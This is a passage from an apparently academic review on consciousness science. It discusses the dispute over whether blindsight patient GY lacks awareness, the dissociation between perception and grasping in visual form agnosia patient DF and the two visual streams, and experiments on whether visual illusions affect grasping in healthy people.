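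Phillips also has to explain why someone with conscious vision would so often deny it. He argues that whatever GY experiences is so unlike normal sight that "seeing" is a poor word for it. In tests by Alexander and Cowey, GY told a red patch from a blue one 92 per cent of the time, but his accuracy fell to 48 per cent if he opened his eyes after the patch appeared. He seems to have detected a sudden change and judged how strongly it struck him, without seeing any colour. He has compared his experience of movement to "a black shadow moving on a black background". He once said that his awareness of some faint stimuli deserved a score of "minus one or minus two", which makes little sense if every denial means he experienced nothing.

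Other influences could add to his caution. Healthy people also tend to be cautious near the limit of their vision. GY has thought of himself as blind on one side since he was eight, and he has spent decades working with scientists who study him because they believe he sees without awareness.

### Michel and Lau's objections

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but ask whether that awareness explains their guesses. If GY has only a vague sense that something happened, he can use it to tell when there was a stimulus, but not whether the stimulus was tilted left or right. He might even get this sense indirectly, for example by noticing that his eyes had moved. This would explain why he reported so much more awareness than seeing in the test with the bright light.

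Brogaard and Gatzia make a similar point about colour. A spectator at a football match may pick out the Swedish fans by their blue and yellow face paint without literally seeing that anyone is Swedish. In the same way, they argue, GY infers "red" from a feeling that red things tend to give him, without experiencing red. Phillips agrees that GY does not experience colours, so the two sides disagree less about this example than the titles of their papers suggest. If the feeling guides the guess, the guess depends on something conscious, even though GY doesn't experience the colour itself. Brogaard and Gatzia also argue that forced choice already controls for bias. That doesn't answer Phillips, because forced choice gives unbiased evidence only that GY has the information. The claim that he is unaware of it still comes from his reports, which are open to bias.

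Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues. The experimenters gave GY weaker stimuli in his sighted field so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the sighted field and 3 per cent in the blind field. Tiredness or a timid personality can't explain this difference, because either would affect both sides equally. If both sets of reports depended on a single signal of equal strength, his criterion for reporting awareness must have been about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side.

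A difference of that size fits the caution that Azzopardi and Cowey measured, so it does not alone refute Phillips. He would also deny that equal scores imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light is red from its position, and may do so as reliably as anyone else. GY might likewise reach the same score from a stranger experience and be less willing to call it seeing. Michel and Lau reply that GY's reports also change *within* the blind field when experimenters alter the contrast or location, in ways that his accuracy does not match. Phillips then has to explain why the experience is less visual in one part of the blind field than in another.

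Michel and Lau also ask Phillips why GY's criterion would wander for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones. Phillips suggests that people need a history of using a kind of information before they can hold a steady criterion for it, and that GY makes no use of stationary things in his blind field in daily life. Michel and Lau answer that there is no evidence that he makes more use of moving ones. On their view, the criterion wanders because GY does not experience the stimulus, so he has no experience to base a "yes" on, as a person who sees it would. Both explanations fit the data, and neither side has tested its own directly.

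Michel and Lau's most general objection concerns the criterion, which Phillips treats as a rule for answering that the patient applies to an experience he has already had. They think there may also be a *perceptual criterion*, a level that sensory activity must reach before it produces any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but nobody concludes that we are always faintly seeing elephants. If brain damage left signals permanently below the perceptual criterion, a patient would see nothing, but his answers would look like those of someone who is cautious about reporting what he sees.

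Signal detection theory can't distinguish these possibilities, because both produce the same hits and false alarms. However, there is independent evidence that perceptual changes can shift the measured criterion. Jin and Glickfeld shifted the criterion in mice, with little effect on sensitivity, by using light to control neurons in V1. They varied the manipulation unpredictably between presentations, too fast for the mice to have adopted a new rule for answering.

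Phillips, who had anticipated this argument, doubts that a perceptual criterion belongs in the theory. He notes that rewording a question changed GY's reports, which looks more like a change in how GY answers than in what he perceives. This is a good reason to believe that some of the caution concerns answers, but it does not show that all of it does, and the mouse experiment makes it harder to dismiss a perceptual criterion as unnecessary. Michel and Lau also ask what result could count as blindsight for someone who attributes every criterion effect to answering. If sensitivity is equal in two conditions and every remaining difference is "only bias", no experiment of this kind could show that awareness had been lost.

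### Scales with more than two answers

If patients put faint experiences in the "no" category, giving them more categories should reveal it. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tried this with GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right part of her vision after a haemorrhage. They briefly showed her a triangle, a circle or a square and asked which it was. In one experiment she also said whether she had seen it. In the next she used the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale, choosing between "clear image", "almost clear image", "weak glimpse" (something was there, but she had no idea what) and "not seen".

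With only "seen" and "not seen" available, GR said "not seen" on 26 of 33 trials in her blind area and still named 12 of those 26 shapes correctly. With the scale, her accuracy followed her ratings closely:

| GR's rating in the blind area | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 7 | 7 |
| Almost clear image | 11 | 8 |
| Weak glimpse | 12 | 3 |
| Not seen | 3 | 0 |

Overgaard and colleagues concluded that GR had set her threshold for "seen" too high and that her vision was degraded but conscious. There were too few trials to give that conclusion much support. With three shapes to choose from, someone guessing would name at least 12 of 26 correctly about one time in eight, so the first experiment is only weak evidence that GR had blindsight at all. Three "not seen" trials are also far too few to show that she could do nothing without awareness. She also called seven images in her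 blind area clear, which is unusual enough to suggest that some of her visual cortex may have survived.

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, ran a much larger study with SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost her entire left V1 to a stroke. She judged five features of stimuli in her blind field, with 320 trials for each feature. In the first experiment she said whether she had seen the feature or guessed it. In the second she used the four-point scale, and the experimenters added blank trials and some stimuli that were meant to be too hard for anyone. She reported awareness of the original stimuli on 11 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second, where she mostly reported a "brief glimpse".

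| Feature | Correct when "guessed" (first experiment) | Correct with "no experience" (second) | Correct with "brief glimpse" (second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical or horizontal | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Red or green | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Light or dark grey | 61% | too few trials | 66% |
| Direction of moving stripes | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| Direction of a moving bar | 55% | 47% | 51% |

In the first experiment, SL's guesses were better than chance for everything except the moving stripes, a pattern typical of type 1 blindsight. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that her blindsight disappeared when she had a better scale for rating her experience. This is a fair reading of the results for light and dark grey. She had said she was guessing on more than half of these trials, but with the scale she reported no experience on fewer than 1 per cent. When she rated her experience as almost clear, she was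 right 77 per cent of the time.

The results for the other features tell us much less. When SL used the scale, she judged these features no better than chance whatever rating she gave, so the results cannot show that her ability depended on awareness. She may still have had some ability to judge orientation. Her accuracy without reported experience was 55 per cent, close to the earlier 57, but it came from about 126 trials instead of 316, so a small effect could easily have been missed. The question she was asked had also changed. A person can glimpse a coloured patch and still be guessing its colour, so a rise in reported glimpses need not mean that her criterion had moved.

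Phillips cites SL as support for his view. Michel and Lau draw the opposite lesson, that she often reported awareness which did not help her in the task. Her ratings distinguished striped patterns from blank trials very well, with a $d'$ of 2.5, but her guesses about the patterns' orientation were at chance. This resembles the blindsense that Garric and colleagues reported in 2019. SL's two results are compatible because detecting a pattern and judging its orientation require different information. But they show that a graded scale can measure awareness of one thing while the forced choice tests another. In a better experiment, the patient would rate how clearly she saw the feature she had to judge.

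### Betting on a guess

Experimenters have also tried to avoid asking subjects about their experience. In post-decision wagering, the subject makes a judgement and bets a small or a large amount on being right. Someone who knows when he is right should bet more on those trials. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) reported that GY detected stimuli correctly 70 per cent of the time but placed the better bet only 48 per cent of the time. They took this as an objective sign that he was unaware of the stimuli.

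Critics replied that the bets did not measure awareness. If wins and losses are equal and a person is right on 70 per cent of trials, he gains on average by betting the maximum every time, even if he has no idea which answers are correct. He could therefore bet perfectly with no awareness of individual stimuli. And someone who sees faintly but hates losing money may bet low on answers he half believes, just as a cautious person may deny seeing a faint stimulus.

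The 2011 experiment with matched stimuli removes part of this difficulty. GY placed high bets as often in his blind field as in his sighted field, so he was no more afraid of losing there. But in the blind field, his high bets matched his correct answers less closely. Michel and Lau infer that he knew he was generally doing well but could not tell which guesses were correct. This is better evidence for a loss of insight than the 2007 result. It doesn't show that he had no insight, because his bets in the blind field still seemed to reflect his accuracy to some extent, as Maniscalco and Lau noted. Information could also have faded between his answer and his bet.

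Peters and Lau designed a betting task whose results don't depend on a person's general confidence. They showed healthy people a masked striped pattern at one of two moments and nothing at the other, asked for its tilt at both, and had them bet on whichever answer they trusted more. Someone who perceives without awareness should get the tilt right more often than chance but bet on the blank as often as on the pattern. They found no significant dissociation of this kind in these participants. Testing a patient like GY this way would be especially informative with stationary patterns.

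### What each outcome would mean for broadcast

According to the workspace theory, conscious contents have been broadcast. So if Phillips is right, GY's information does enter the workspace, as a weak and unfamiliar content, and his denials reflect what he decides to call seeing. Blindsight would no longer be evidence for processing outside the workspace. It would not be evidence for partial broadcast either, because every consumer would have the information. But it would create a different problem for the theory, since ignition is supposed to amplify whatever crosses the threshold, and we would not expect a content to stay weak after being broadcast.

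A perceptual criterion fits the theory more naturally. In the monkey recordings described earlier, the criterion corresponded to the threshold for ignition. If GY's signals stay below that threshold and still influence his guesses, they influence them from outside the workspace. Phillips can therefore agree with Michel and Lau on every hit and false alarm and still disagree about where the criterion lies. Phillips places it where a broadcast content becomes an answer, while Michel and Lau place it where a signal would have to enter the workspace.

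The answer may depend on the stimulus. GY probably has some conscious experience when shown fast movement, and one signal seems to explain both his reports and his guesses. When shown a colour, he may consciously feel that something happened without experiencing the colour that caused the feeling. Only the feeling would then be broadcast to the workspace. Because the feeling and the colour are separate contents, this would not be partial broadcast, although it is easy to mistake for it.

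In a case of partial broadcast, the same content would reach the forced choice but not the judgement that something was there, and sensitivity would have to be measured fairly in both. The results from the blindsight patient GY with stationary stripes come closest. But as long as they can be explained equally well by variation in his criterion for saying that something was there, they aren't evidence that some system failed to receive the content.

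The exclusion task, in which GY tended to name the location he was supposed to avoid, also becomes less decisive. Phillips suggests that GY may have named the location with the stronger signal and reversed his answer only when he judged that he had seen the pattern. A very cautious criterion for seeing would then produce the same errors even if the information had reached the workspace. Experimenters could check this by telling him to guess the location and then name the opposite one, whether or not he thought he had seen anything. If he still named the true location, caution about what counts as seeing could not explain the error.

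## Patient DF and the two visual streams

Much of the argument about blindsight concerns how much evidence a patient demands before he says he saw something. Visual form agnosia mostly avoids this problem, because patients know that an object is in front of them even though they can't make out its shape. An experimenter can ask such a patient to show the object's width with her finger and thumb, which doesn't require her to decide whether to say she saw something.

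The best-known patient is DF. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her, and lack of oxygen damaged her brain. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she came out of her coma unable to recognise common objects or her husband by sight. She improved a little in the following weeks but could never again identify things by their shape.

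DF cannot tell a triangle from a circle. She still sees colours and textures and uses them to identify objects. She also recognises people by their voices and objects by touch, so she has not forgotten what things are. *The objects of action and perception* (Goodale and Humphrey, 1998) reports that she cannot see outlines, whether they are defined by brightness, colour, movement or depth. She detects fine stripes about as well as other people but cannot say which way they run. Her early visual processing therefore seems to pick up much of the detail needed to see shapes, and the failure seems to come later.

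### Posting a card and picking up a block

DF walked through cluttered rooms without difficulty, which surprised people who knew how little she could see. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues recall in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* that when an examiner held up a pencil, she couldn't say whether it was upright or horizontal, but she turned her hand the right way to take it.

Goodale, Milner and colleagues tested this formally in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991). They placed a slot in front of DF and changed its angle from trial to trial. In one task she kept her arm still and turned a hand-held card to match the slot, and her matches were very poor. In the other she reached out and put the same card through the slot, as if posting a letter, and she did this about as well as healthy people. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*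 describes video recordings from an earlier version of the test, in which her hand started to turn in the right direction as soon as it left its starting position. This rules out the possibility that she found the angle by bumping the card against the edges.

The other experiment used flat rectangular blocks named after the psychologist Robert Efron, who had tested an earlier patient with similar symptoms. The blocks differ in width and length but have the same surface area, texture, weight and colour, so a patient can tell them apart only by their shape. DF could not say whether two blocks were the same shape. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them was unrelated to the actual width. But when she reached out to pick up a block, she opened her finger and thumb wider for wider blocks before her hand touched them.

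Researchers measure this adjustment by the slope of a line relating the hand's largest opening during the reach to the object's width. A slope of 0.5 means that the hand opens half a millimetre more for every extra millimetre of width. When Whitwell and colleagues repeated the test with blocks 2, 3.5 and 5 centimetres wide, DF's slope was 0.38 for grasping and 0.06 for showing the width, compared with averages of 0.65 and 0.95 for 24 healthy women. DF therefore opened her hand about 11 millimetres further for the widest block than for the narrowest when she grasped them, but less than 2 millimetres further when she tried to show their widths.

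DF used the same finger and thumb in both tasks, so a blocked connection to the hand can't explain her failure. Information about width reached the processes that prepare a grasp, but she could not use it to make a deliberate judgement, even one she expressed with her hand.

### What the two streams do

The ventral stream runs from primary visual cortex to the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs to the posterior parietal cortex. In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed, mainly from work on monkeys, that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. Researchers often call these the "what" and "where" pathways.

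DF does not fit this division. If only the ventral stream processed shape and size, damage there should have made her clumsy with shapes as well as unable to recognise them. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed a different division in 1992 and developed it in a book in 1995. On their account, both streams process an object's size, shape, orientation and position, but in different ways because they serve different outputs. The British Psychological Society's *One brain* dates their change of mind to December 1990, when they began to think of the contrast as "what versus how".

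Both streams receive signals from primary visual cortex (V1), but the dorsal stream also receives some from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar, a route that bypasses V1 and may support blindsight. DF's V1 is largely intact, so her dorsal stream could still receive both kinds of input.

The streams differ in their frames of reference. To pick up a cup, the brain needs the cup's actual size and its position relative to the hand, and it has to update both if the person moves. To recognise the cup, the brain finds it more useful to know how the cup's parts relate to each other and where it stands among other objects. Goodale and Humphrey illustrate the difference with television. Viewers can easily follow a scene in which everything is the wrong size and in the wrong place, but they could not use the picture to reach for the objects it shows. On their account, the ventral stream computes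 mainly relative sizes and positions, and the dorsal stream converts visual signals into the real distances that a particular movement requires.

DF's depth perception gives this some support. The two eyes see an object from slightly different positions, so their images don't quite match. The brain can use the mismatch for a single object, relative to where the eyes are pointing, or compare the mismatches for two objects. *Effects of cortical damage on binocular depth perception* describes tests by Read and colleagues in which DF used the first kind of information at least as well as healthy people. Healthy people do better when they can also compare two objects, but DF did not improve.

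The two streams' outputs matter most for the question of broadcast. Goodale and Humphrey write that the perceptual system feeds memory, knowledge of meanings, spatial reasoning, planning and communication, and is not tied to any particular movement. This list nearly matches the systems usually said to receive information from the workspace. The dorsal stream, by contrast, contains separate modules for eye movements, reaching and grasping, each of which converts visual input into one kind of movement.

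These modules have been compared with the visual system of the frog. In one experiment, a researcher rerouted the nerve fibres from a frog's eyes to the wrong side of its midbrain. The frog then snapped at a point on the opposite side from its prey, mirroring the prey's position, but it still walked round barriers normally because a separate, undamaged set of fibres controlled that behaviour. If human grasping works similarly, DF's grip depends on processing outside the workspace. She would decide to pick up the block, which she knows is there, and a dedicated module would set how wide her hand opens.

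But Milner and Goodale were not writing about the workspace, and the anatomy does not settle how their two streams relate to it. Part of the proposed workspace also lies in parietal cortex, so activity there could belong to a grasping module or to the broadcasting network, and a brain scan would not easily distinguish them.

In 2006 the neuropsychologist Schenk proposed a different division between what DF can and cannot do. He found that she did well in both perceptual and movement tasks when they required positions relative to her hand, and badly in both when they required positions relative to another object. If so, she lacks a kind of spatial information rather than a way of using it. Her case would then be less like a route dedicated to movement, because the information she retains can guide perceptual judgements too. In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in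 a patient with visual form agnosia*, Schenk and Milner also reported that DF distinguishes shapes better while she is making a visually guided movement. The shape information may reach her judgements indirectly, for instance if she can sense what her hand is preparing to do.

### DF's brain damage

James and colleagues scanned DF's brain in 2003 and found damage on both sides to the lateral occipital cortex, an area of the ventral stream that responds to the shapes of objects. They recorded strong activity at the front of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, while she grasped objects. Neurons in the corresponding part of a monkey's brain respond both to the shape of an object and to the hand movements needed to grasp it. Since DF's shape area no longer works, this activity is good evidence that the brain can prepare a grasp without that area.

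A scan shows only that an area is active during grasping. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* reviews the causal evidence, which comes from experiments on healthy people in which magnetic pulses to the front of this fold disturb the way they shape their hands. Evidence for the ventral side also comes from monkeys with damaged inferotemporal cortex, which are very poor at recognising objects but can still catch flying insects and pick bits of food out of narrow slots.

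Later scans gave more evidence that DF's brain damage extends beyond the ventral stream. Carbon monoxide poisoning harms the brain diffusely, and doctors had already seen some damage in her left parieto-occipital cortex, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet. James and colleagues confirmed this damage and found that tissue had wasted on both sides. By 2013, another team had found damage to the parieto-occipital cortex in both hemispheres. This area belongs to the dorsal stream, so under Milner and Goodale's theory, DF should have some trouble with movement.

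DF points accurately to an object when she looks straight at it, but she makes large errors in pointing to objects off to the side and opens her hand less appropriately when reaching for them. Her parieto-occipital cortex is damaged and shows little or no activity when she reaches. This damage probably explains the errors, as Whitwell and colleagues argue, but it also makes DF a less clear example of what the dorsal stream can do alone.

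Other patients make the theory less dependent on DF. Karnath and colleagues (2009) described JS, whose strokes damaged the ventral stream on both sides of the brain, closer to the midline than DF's injuries. He too could grasp objects whose shape he could not perceive. A young woman with damage to V1 on one side adjusted her grip to unseen objects in her blind field. Her case connects DF's grasping with the blindsight patients' pointing and suggests that information about size can reach the parietal lobe without passing through V1.

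### The opposite pattern in optic ataxia

People with optic ataxia, a disorder that follows damage to the posterior parietal cortex, misreach for things they can see and describe. They can usually guide the same movements by other senses, so the problem is not paralysis. In 1988, Perenin and Vighetto asked such patients to put a hand through a slot. The patients could say how the slot was tilted but often turned the hand wrongly. Other patients misjudge how far to open the hand when reaching for an object, although they estimate its size accurately.

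A 1994 experiment by Goodale and colleagues provides the closest comparison with DF. It used smooth, irregular shapes like flattened pebbles. To pick one up between finger and thumb without letting it slip, a person must use its whole outline to find two opposite points where the grip is stable. A patient known as RV, who had damage to the occipito-parietal region on both sides of the brain, could tell the shapes apart but often put her fingers in the wrong places, whereas DF chose stable points even though she could not tell the shapes apart.

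There are several reasons to doubt that DF and optic ataxia form a clean double dissociation, although reviews such as *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* still present them as one. Optic ataxia most often affects reaching towards the edge of vision, where DF also fails. Karnath and Perenin compared 16 patients who had optic ataxia with others whose parietal damage had not caused it. All 16 misreached for targets to the side, and the damage that distinguished them from the other patients was greatest in areas that include the parieto-occipital cortex, which is also damaged in DF.

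Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, concluded that DF is not the mirror image of patients with optic ataxia. They suggested that either some movements may need the ventral stream, or DF may have mild optic ataxia as well as agnosia. The second explanation leaves Milner and Goodale's theory intact and fits the scans. But it means the comparison is clear only for objects in the centre of vision, where some patients with optic ataxia fail and DF mostly succeeds.

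Poor grasping in optic ataxia may also be a side effect of poor reaching. Patient MH opened his hand wrongly for objects on his affected side when he had to reach for them, but his grip was normal when they were close enough to pick up without reaching. So a misjudged grip does not always mean the brain has failed to process an object's size for action.

Even in the centre of vision, DF's movements are not quite normal. Himmelbach and colleagues (2012) compared her early results with those of 20 new healthy volunteers of her age. Her grip on rectangular blocks was within their range, but she posted the card slightly less well and chose somewhat worse grasp points on the pebbles. Whitwell and colleagues later found a modest but significant deficit in her grasping of blocks across all the comparable studies, though her deficit in judging width was far larger in every one. This meets the usual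 statistical standard for a dissociation, which requires a much greater deficit in one task than in the other, but it is a weaker result than the normal grasping that made her famous.

The posting task is useful as evidence only if posting and matching require the same information. Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation* that they don't, because a person can post a card by keeping its edges clear of the slot's edges. This brings the card to the right angle without the brain having to work out that angle.

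They tested the idea on healthy people using the oblique effect, our tendency to judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. This bias appeared when people matched the card to the slot but not when they posted it. Milner and Goodale could explain this if the dorsal stream is not subject to the bias. But they also hold that a person who acts after a delay has to rely on the ventral stream's stored percept, so delayed posting should show the bias. When Hesse and colleagues added a one-second delay and adjusted the card's starting position so that every slot required the same amount of turning, the bias still did not appear.

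This is a reasonable objection to the claim that DF's hand uses the same information that her judgement lacks. However, the experiment did not test DF, and its conclusion depends on the theory's assumption about delay. Even if the objection is right, DF's brain may still have information she can't report. The positions of a slot's two ends fix its angle, so if she can steer a card between them, her brain has what it would need to work out the tilt. The finding does weaken the case for partial broadcast, because positions relative to the hand and the angle of a slot may be separate contents.

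### Whether DF's grasp depends on touch

DF feels how wide a block is when she picks it up, but not when she only shows its width. Thomas Schenk argued in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn* (2012) that this difference in haptic (active touch) feedback explains her success at grasping. On his account, DF's vision for size is poor in every task, but after each grasp she can compare what she saw with what she felt and correct the next one.

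To test this, he used a mirror to make DF see a cylinder at a location behind the mirror, where he could place a matching cylinder or leave the space empty. She grasped normally when the matching cylinder was there, but when the space was empty, her grip no longer varied with the width of the cylinder she saw. Her view was the same in both cases, so vision alone did not seem to be enough to guide her grip.

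Whitwell, Milner and Goodale think that the empty space turned the task into a pantomime. Someone who can't touch the object has to act out a grasp based on how the object looks to them, which DF cannot do. She also fails to adjust her grip when she has to act two seconds after an object has gone. The healthy people in Schenk's experiment provide some evidence for the pantomime explanation. Their slopes became much steeper when there was nothing to grasp, close to those people produce when they show a width with their fingers.

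The two explanations make different predictions when touching an object gives no information about the width of the one seen. Whitwell and colleagues repeated the mirror experiment with a hidden cylinder that was always 4.8 centimetres wide, while the cylinder in the mirror was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres wide. They did not tell DF or the 24 healthy volunteers that the hidden cylinder's width stayed the same. They also ordered the trials so that someone who only copied the width she had felt on the previous trial would show no adjustment.

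| Task with cylinders | DF's slope | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping, seen directly | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping in the mirror, hidden cylinder matches | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Grasping in the mirror, hidden cylinder never changes | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Showing the width with finger and thumb | 0.65 | 1.03 |

DF's grip still followed the cylinder she saw, and the unchanging cylinder reduced her grasping slope no more than it reduced other people's. None of her slopes differed significantly from those of the healthy volunteers, but all were lower, and comparing one patient with 24 volunteers can easily miss a moderate deficit.

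The experiment is also less decisive against Schenk than it appears. The trials with the unchanging cylinder came straight after 38 trials in which touch had matched sight, so DF may still have been using a correction she had learned earlier. A wider cylinder is also larger overall, which isn't true of Efron's blocks. DF could show the cylinders' widths fairly well, presumably by judging their overall size, and she might have used the same cue to grasp them. Whitwell and colleagues make this criticism of Schenk's cylinders, but it also applies to their own mirror experiment.

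Some older results avoid both difficulties. In 1994, DF still partly adjusted her grip to an object when she reached to a spot beside it and touched only the table. In a 2002 study by Westwood and colleagues, she adjusted her grip to flat shapes that she could not pick up. The shapes had equal areas, and the tabletop felt the same whatever their width. These results are hard to explain if DF needs to feel an object's width, and they predate Schenk's challenge, so they were not designed to answer it.

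Schenk's account also implies that touch should help DF judge width. Whitwell and colleagues asked her to show the widths of equal-area blocks and let her pick up each block straight afterwards. After 30 trials, the slope relating her estimates to the actual widths was 0.08, no better than chance. Schenk himself found that accurate touch did not help when the cylinder DF had to grasp stood in a different place from the one she saw. Her grip did not follow its width, although she could feel the correct width every time. Schenk's explanation is that DF can combine sight and touch only when they concern the same place, while Whitwell and colleagues reply that nobody makes a normal grasp towards a spot that looks empty.

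They also disagree about a condition in which trials with and without the hidden cylinder were randomly mixed. Schenk reported that DF's grip was better in this condition than when the cylinder was never present. Whitwell and Buckingham, in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, pointed out that his test compared her change with the healthy group's, and that much of the difference may have come from a drop in that group's slopes.

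On the present evidence, DF needs to touch something at the end of a reach, but the contact need not give her information about the object's width. Whitwell and colleagues accept that the need for contact is a real change to the original theory, which did not include it. Ganel and Goodale, in *Still holding after all these years*, continue to defend her dissociation. The strongest evidence for it is now her grasping of equal-area shapes in central vision. The evidence from the posting task that first made her widely known is now more doubtful.

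## Whether visual control of action is unconscious in healthy people

Patient DF can grasp objects whose shapes she cannot see, which shows what a damaged brain can do without a working shape area. An intact brain may work differently, because its ventral stream also processes the object and is connected to the dorsal stream, so it may help guide the hand whenever possible. DF has also had decades to find new ways of reaching for things. In *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) regard experiments on healthy people as especially important because researchers still dispute what DF and similar patients show.

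The idea that vision controls action unconsciously combines the claims that dorsal processing can steer a movement without help from the ventral stream, that it contributes nothing to what a person experiences, and that the person cannot report the information that steers the hand. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Dorsal processing might steer the hand unaided and still affect experience, and someone might experience a thing too briefly to report it. But if all three claims are true of healthy people, then anyone who picks up a cup is probably using visual information that never enters the workspace.

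### Grasping a disc that looks the wrong size

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when surrounded by small circles than by large ones. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, tested whether the illusion also affects how people grip the disc. They showed 14 people two thin discs side by side, one among small circles and the other among large ones. People picked up one disc if the two looked equal in size and the other if they looked different, so the experimenters could measure both judgement and grip on each trial. On some trials the discs were equal but looked different, and on others they were different but looked equal.

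The hand's widest opening before contact depended mainly on the disc's true size. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that separate visual processes serve skilled movement and conscious perception. But the illusion did affect the grip. Kopiske and colleagues, who collected the figures from earlier studies, report that people opened their hands 1.6 millimetres wider for a disc among small circles than for the same disc among large ones. Smeets and Brenner (2006) observe in *10 Years of Illusions* that accounts of the experiment often reduce it to the claim that action is immune to illusions. They conclude that the experiment does not firmly support the idea of two visual systems.

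Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the two tasks were not matched. People judged the discs by comparing them directly, each in its misleading surroundings, but they needed the size of only one disc to grasp it. Franz and colleagues found that direct comparison makes the illusion about 50 per cent larger than the sum of its effects when people compare each disc separately with a plain one. If the separate effects add up to 1.6 millimetres, direct comparison will give about 2.4. A grip that followed apparent size perfectly would then differ by only 1.6 millimetres between the two discs, so the hand would appear to have partly escaped the illusion.

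Researchers also drew opposite conclusions from nearly identical effects of the illusion on grip. Haffenden and Goodale (1998) tested 18 people and found an effect of 1 millimetre, which they could not distinguish from zero. Pavani and colleagues (1999) tested the same number and found an effect of 0.95 millimetres, but their measurements varied less, so the effect was statistically reliable, and they judged it comparable to the effect on perception. In six studies that used the original arrangement of circles, the effect on grip ranged only from 0.95 to 1.6 millimetres, while the effect on perception varied far more.

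### How the measure changes the result

Much of that disagreement comes from manual estimation, in which people show an object's width with finger and thumb. People exaggerate size differences in this task, which makes it a less suitable comparison with grasping than its use of the same fingers suggests. In Haffenden and Goodale's study, people held their fingers about 1.6 millimetres further apart for each extra millimetre of a disc's actual width. An illusion that makes a disc look 1 millimetre wider should therefore add about 1.6 millimetres to a manual estimate but only about 0.8 to a grip, because the hand typically opens about 0.8 millimetres further for each extra millimetre of width when grasping. The raw effects would differ by a factor of two even if both tasks used the same apparent size.

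Franz's remedy is to divide each effect by the slope that relates the response to real size:

$$\text{corrected effect} = \frac{\text{raw effect}}{\text{slope}}$$

In the example, both tasks then give an illusion of 1 millimetre.

Some supporters of the dorsal-ventral account doubted that this correction was legitimate. A good reason to accept it is that measures everyone regards as perceptual give different results without it. Kopiske and colleagues used two versions of manual estimation and a standard matching test, in which people chose the circle that matched the disc from a printed series. Before correction, the illusion's effect on manual estimates differed from its effect on matching in five of six comparisons, while its effect on grasping did not differ significantly from its effect on matching in any. So without the correction, a researcher would find a dissociation by comparing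 grasping with manual estimates but not by comparing it with matching.

### The four-laboratory replication

Supporters of the account also suggested that the circles affect grip because people treat them as obstacles. In the usual display, the large circles lie about a finger's width from the disc, but the small circles are too close for fingers to fit in between, so people may open their hands wide enough to clear them. Goodale's laboratory reported that the effect disappeared when the gaps were equal, but Franz and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people in 2003 and still found the effect.

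Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people, 36 in each of four laboratories, to settle the disagreement. Reviewers approved the design before anyone collected data. The participants grasped discs 28, 30 or 32 millimetres wide, and their goggles went opaque once the hand had moved 2 centimetres, so they could not correct their grip by watching their hand.

| Circles around the disc | Gap | Average widest grip |
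|---|---|---|
| Small and near | 3–5 mm | 69.1 mm |
| Small and far | 11–13 mm | 68.5 mm |
| Large and near | 3–5 mm | 68.0 mm |
| Large and far | 11–13 mm | 68.0 mm |

People opened their hands half a millimetre wider for small, far circles than for large, near ones. This small but statistically reliable difference is what we would expect if grip follows apparent size, and the opposite of what we would expect if the circles acted as obstacles. In the traditional comparison, between small, near circles and large, far ones, the corrected effect on grip was about 4 per cent of the disc's width. It did not differ significantly from the effect on any of the three perceptual measures.

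The experimenters also chose two discs for each person that looked equal in different surroundings, although one was on average 1.15 millimetres wider. If grip followed true size, it should have been about a millimetre wider for that disc. The actual difference in grip was much smaller, not statistically reliable, and about what the slight remaining difference in the discs' apparent size would produce. The data were more than 400 times as likely if grip followed apparent size as if it followed true size.

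Differences between individuals fit this picture less well. If one estimate of size serves both tasks, people who show a strong illusion in perception should also show a strong one in grasping. Kopiske and colleagues found nine correlations between the two effects, ranging from −0.04 to 0.30, with five reliably above zero. They calculated that measurement noise would limit even a perfect relationship to a correlation of between about 0.4 and 0.6, but most of the values fell well below that. The analysis they had planned in advance favoured no correlation in five of the nine cases, while a later one, which they considered more suitable, favoured a positive correlation in five.

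Whitwell and Goodale replied that only two displays shown side by side provide a proper test. *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016) points out that Goodale's group had earlier used single displays for the same purpose. The theory also does not explain why the illusion should affect grasping with a single display but not with a pair. According to Kopiske and colleagues, Whitwell and Goodale now accept that single displays affect grip and perception to a similar degree, and that obstacles do not explain this.

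Whitwell and Goodale prefer Haffenden and Goodale's 1998 study, which used pairs of displays and, after correction, still shows a larger illusion in manual estimates than in grasping. But the illusion was about 4.7 millimetres in manual estimates and only 2.4 in a matching task, the study's other perceptual measure. The matching task should have given the larger figure because it involved direct comparison. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that perception and grasping use different estimates of size.

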